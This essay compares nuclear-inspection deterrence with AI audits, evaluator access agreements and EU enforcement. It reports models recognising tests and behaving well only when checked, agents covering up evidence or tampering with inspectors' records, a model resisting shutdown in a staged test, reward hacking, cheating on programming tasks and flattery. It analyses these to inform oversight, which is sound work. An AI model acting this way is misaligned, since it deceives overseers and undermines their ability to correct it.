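A government that wants a nuclear weapon usually still wants one after inspectors leave. A model starts each conversation from the same weights and carries nothing over from earlier ones unless a product gives it notes. The threat of a later penalty could affect a model's behaviour only if that behaviour depended on outcomes beyond the current conversation. Training can produce an objective that holds across many situations, as it did in Anthropic's model that exploited reward models' mistakes. But researchers deliberately trained that objective into the model, and it concerned getting high scores rather than the model's own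 future.

Audits could deter a model only if it knew that they take place but could not tell when one was under way. A developer could tell the model about audits through training documents or instructions. It is harder to prevent the model from recognising individual tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become good at doing. Regular fare dodgers in Munich have a similar advantage, because they often spot the inspectors before a check begins.

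Suppose half of the situations a model encounters are tests, and it recognises 90% of those tests. If it behaves well only in the tests it recognises, unrecognised tests make up 9% of the situations in which it misbehaves (5 ÷ 55). Even if the developer detects every violation in a test, the chance of catching any given violation is well below the 20% threshold.

Monitoring ordinary use would help, because the model could no longer assume that nobody was checking. But monitoring deters misbehaviour only if it detects enough of it. METR's *Updates* reports that one employee each from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. In October 2026 they reported several new vulnerabilities. METR also warned that month that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. A model can't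 expel inspectors as a state can, but an agent with access to a company's computers may be able to tamper with the records inspectors rely on.

It is also unclear what would count as a penalty for a model. Sanctions hurt a government while it goes on pursuing its aims, but retraining a model may remove the objective that the threat was meant to influence. Retraining or deletion could work as a threat only if the model's behaviour already tended to protect that objective. Even then, the model might resist, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did in the staged email test after researchers suppressed its internal patterns for words such as "fake". This is weak evidence about real situations, but it shows that threatening a model with shutdown does not always make it obey.

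Successful deterrence would also leave the unwanted objective in place. That is acceptable to the IAEA, which isn't trying to change what governments want. A developer has more reason to worry, because a model that behaves well only while somebody is checking may behave differently once it runs on a customer's computers.

### Flaws that nobody chose

Many unwanted behaviours involve no decision to conceal anything. A model may flatter users because raters gave flattering answers high scores during training. It isn't hiding the habit or weighing its benefits against the risk of discovery, so threats can't deter it. The nuclear industry has similar problems, such as the leaking pipe at Thorp, which no sanction would have prevented.

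A habit that a model shows only in rare circumstances may look like concealment to an outside observer. The cause might be a strategy for avoiding detection or a few bad examples in the training data. The developer has to find and remove the flaw in either case, but the model could respond to a threat only if it were following a strategy.

The arithmetic of the inspection game still applies to training, even though nobody has to be deterred. Suppose a model sometimes cheats on programming tasks, and a checking program catches some of the cheating. If undetected cheating scores one point more than honest work and detected cheating scores four points less, cheating has the higher average score whenever the checker catches less than 20% of it. Training will tend to strengthen the habit below that rate and weaken it above.

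Unlike the IAEA, the developer can set this penalty as high as it likes. But the 20% figure is an average over all cheating. If the checker always catches one trick but never another, training will suppress the first and reward the second, however large the penalty is.

A developer can also change a model it finds faulty, a remedy the IAEA lacks. Deterrence therefore matters less, at least for flaws the developer has found. But the developer can keep changing the model until an audit finds nothing, which is one reason it matters who carries out the audit.

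### What the developer stands to lose

The IAEA doesn't operate the plants it inspects or sell their electricity. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency and a member state each pay their own costs, and the IAEA pays for any extra measurements its inspectors request (paragraph 15). A state may reject individual inspectors, but if repeated refusals impede inspections, the matter goes to the agency's board (paragraph 9).

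The developer of an AI model has much more access to it than inspectors have to a state, but the developer also sells the model. A serious flaw can delay a release or require expensive retraining, and competitors may release their models in the meantime. This can affect an audit even when staff are honest, because they have to decide when to stop testing and whether an odd result reflects a flaw in the model or in the test. A company that needs to release a product may be quicker to blame the test.

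Missing a flaw can also be expensive. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The risk of being sued gives a developer a reason to look for flaws, but a lawsuit may come years after a release, while the revenue starts immediately.

Outside review has already found weaknesses in a developer's account of its own models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concludes that part of Anthropic's February risk report does not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. The review does not show that Anthropic's conclusion was wrong or that commercial pressure caused the mistakes.

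Some conflict of interest remains when a company hires an outside evaluator. Cen and Alur call auditors external if the organisation hires them and third-party if it does not. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, is external by this definition. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

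METR is closer to a third-party auditor. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies have provided model access and tokens for them. In August 2026 it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it still depends on companies for access, and an evaluator that loses access can't evaluate the next model. It therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with them even if it has no financial stake. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected the organisation's judgment, including how readily it challenged redactions.

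### Negotiating access to the company

Developers can inspect a model without its consent, but outside evaluators need the developer's permission. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a White House document together with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The document includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

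The terms discussed in private were more restrictive at first. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, much as officials escort nuclear inspectors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

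Anthropic then agreed to more access than the early talks suggested. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

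OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One assessment covers reinforcement learning, training that strengthens behaviour according to how well it scores.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
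| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff the team may interview |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
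| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's work is the closest to the inspection of weights and activations that a developer can do itself and the least like an independent audit. Zvi compares it to contract work. Apollo has stronger protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the resulting gaps affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

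Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators may also ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

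The critics are right that these terms fall short of what Altman promised, since evaluators must work without Slack and get permission to talk to staff, restrictions that few employees face. An evaluator may still find something important, as an inspector at an agreed strategic point may. But as Zvi points out, none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

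Even with more access, evaluators would still have to interpret what they find. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, initially had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that those agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. This account comes from *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the criticism of the analysis is Greenblatt's own.

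The nuclear system also restricts publication. Under paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may give its board specific information about inspections, but it needs a board decision and the agreement of the states concerned to publish even summaries of a state's nuclear material. Confidentiality therefore doesn't by itself make an inspector dependent. But the IAEA can take its findings to a board of governments, while an AI evaluator that loses an argument over redactions may be able to do little more than say so publicly.

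### What the European Commission can demand

European law gives officials access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. According to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), Article 92 of the AI Act lets the office obtain access to a model when an evaluation requires it.

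The inspection game fits a company better than it fits a model. A company has lasting aims, knows that officials may investigate, and can lose money. A company with a turnover of €40 billion would face a maximum fine of €1.2 billion. If hiding a flaw were worth €300 million, a 20% chance of paying the full fine would make concealment unprofitable on average. If it were worth €3 billion, the chance would have to exceed 71%.

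The Commission's chance of catching a company is hard to estimate. Its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and has set up a whistleblower channel. But the Commission depends partly on what companies disclose. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

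In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), a Commission official said the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Researchers and campaign groups urged it to use its powers early. On 29 August it sent its first binding requests for information, some about security and independent evaluations of models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can evaluate a model itself if a company's answers are insufficient. Its evaluators would then have the same difficulty as the developer in recognising an unintended objective. A fine may deter a company from hiding a known flaw, but not from overlooking one. A company that expects to be fined for bad findings may also search less thoroughly.
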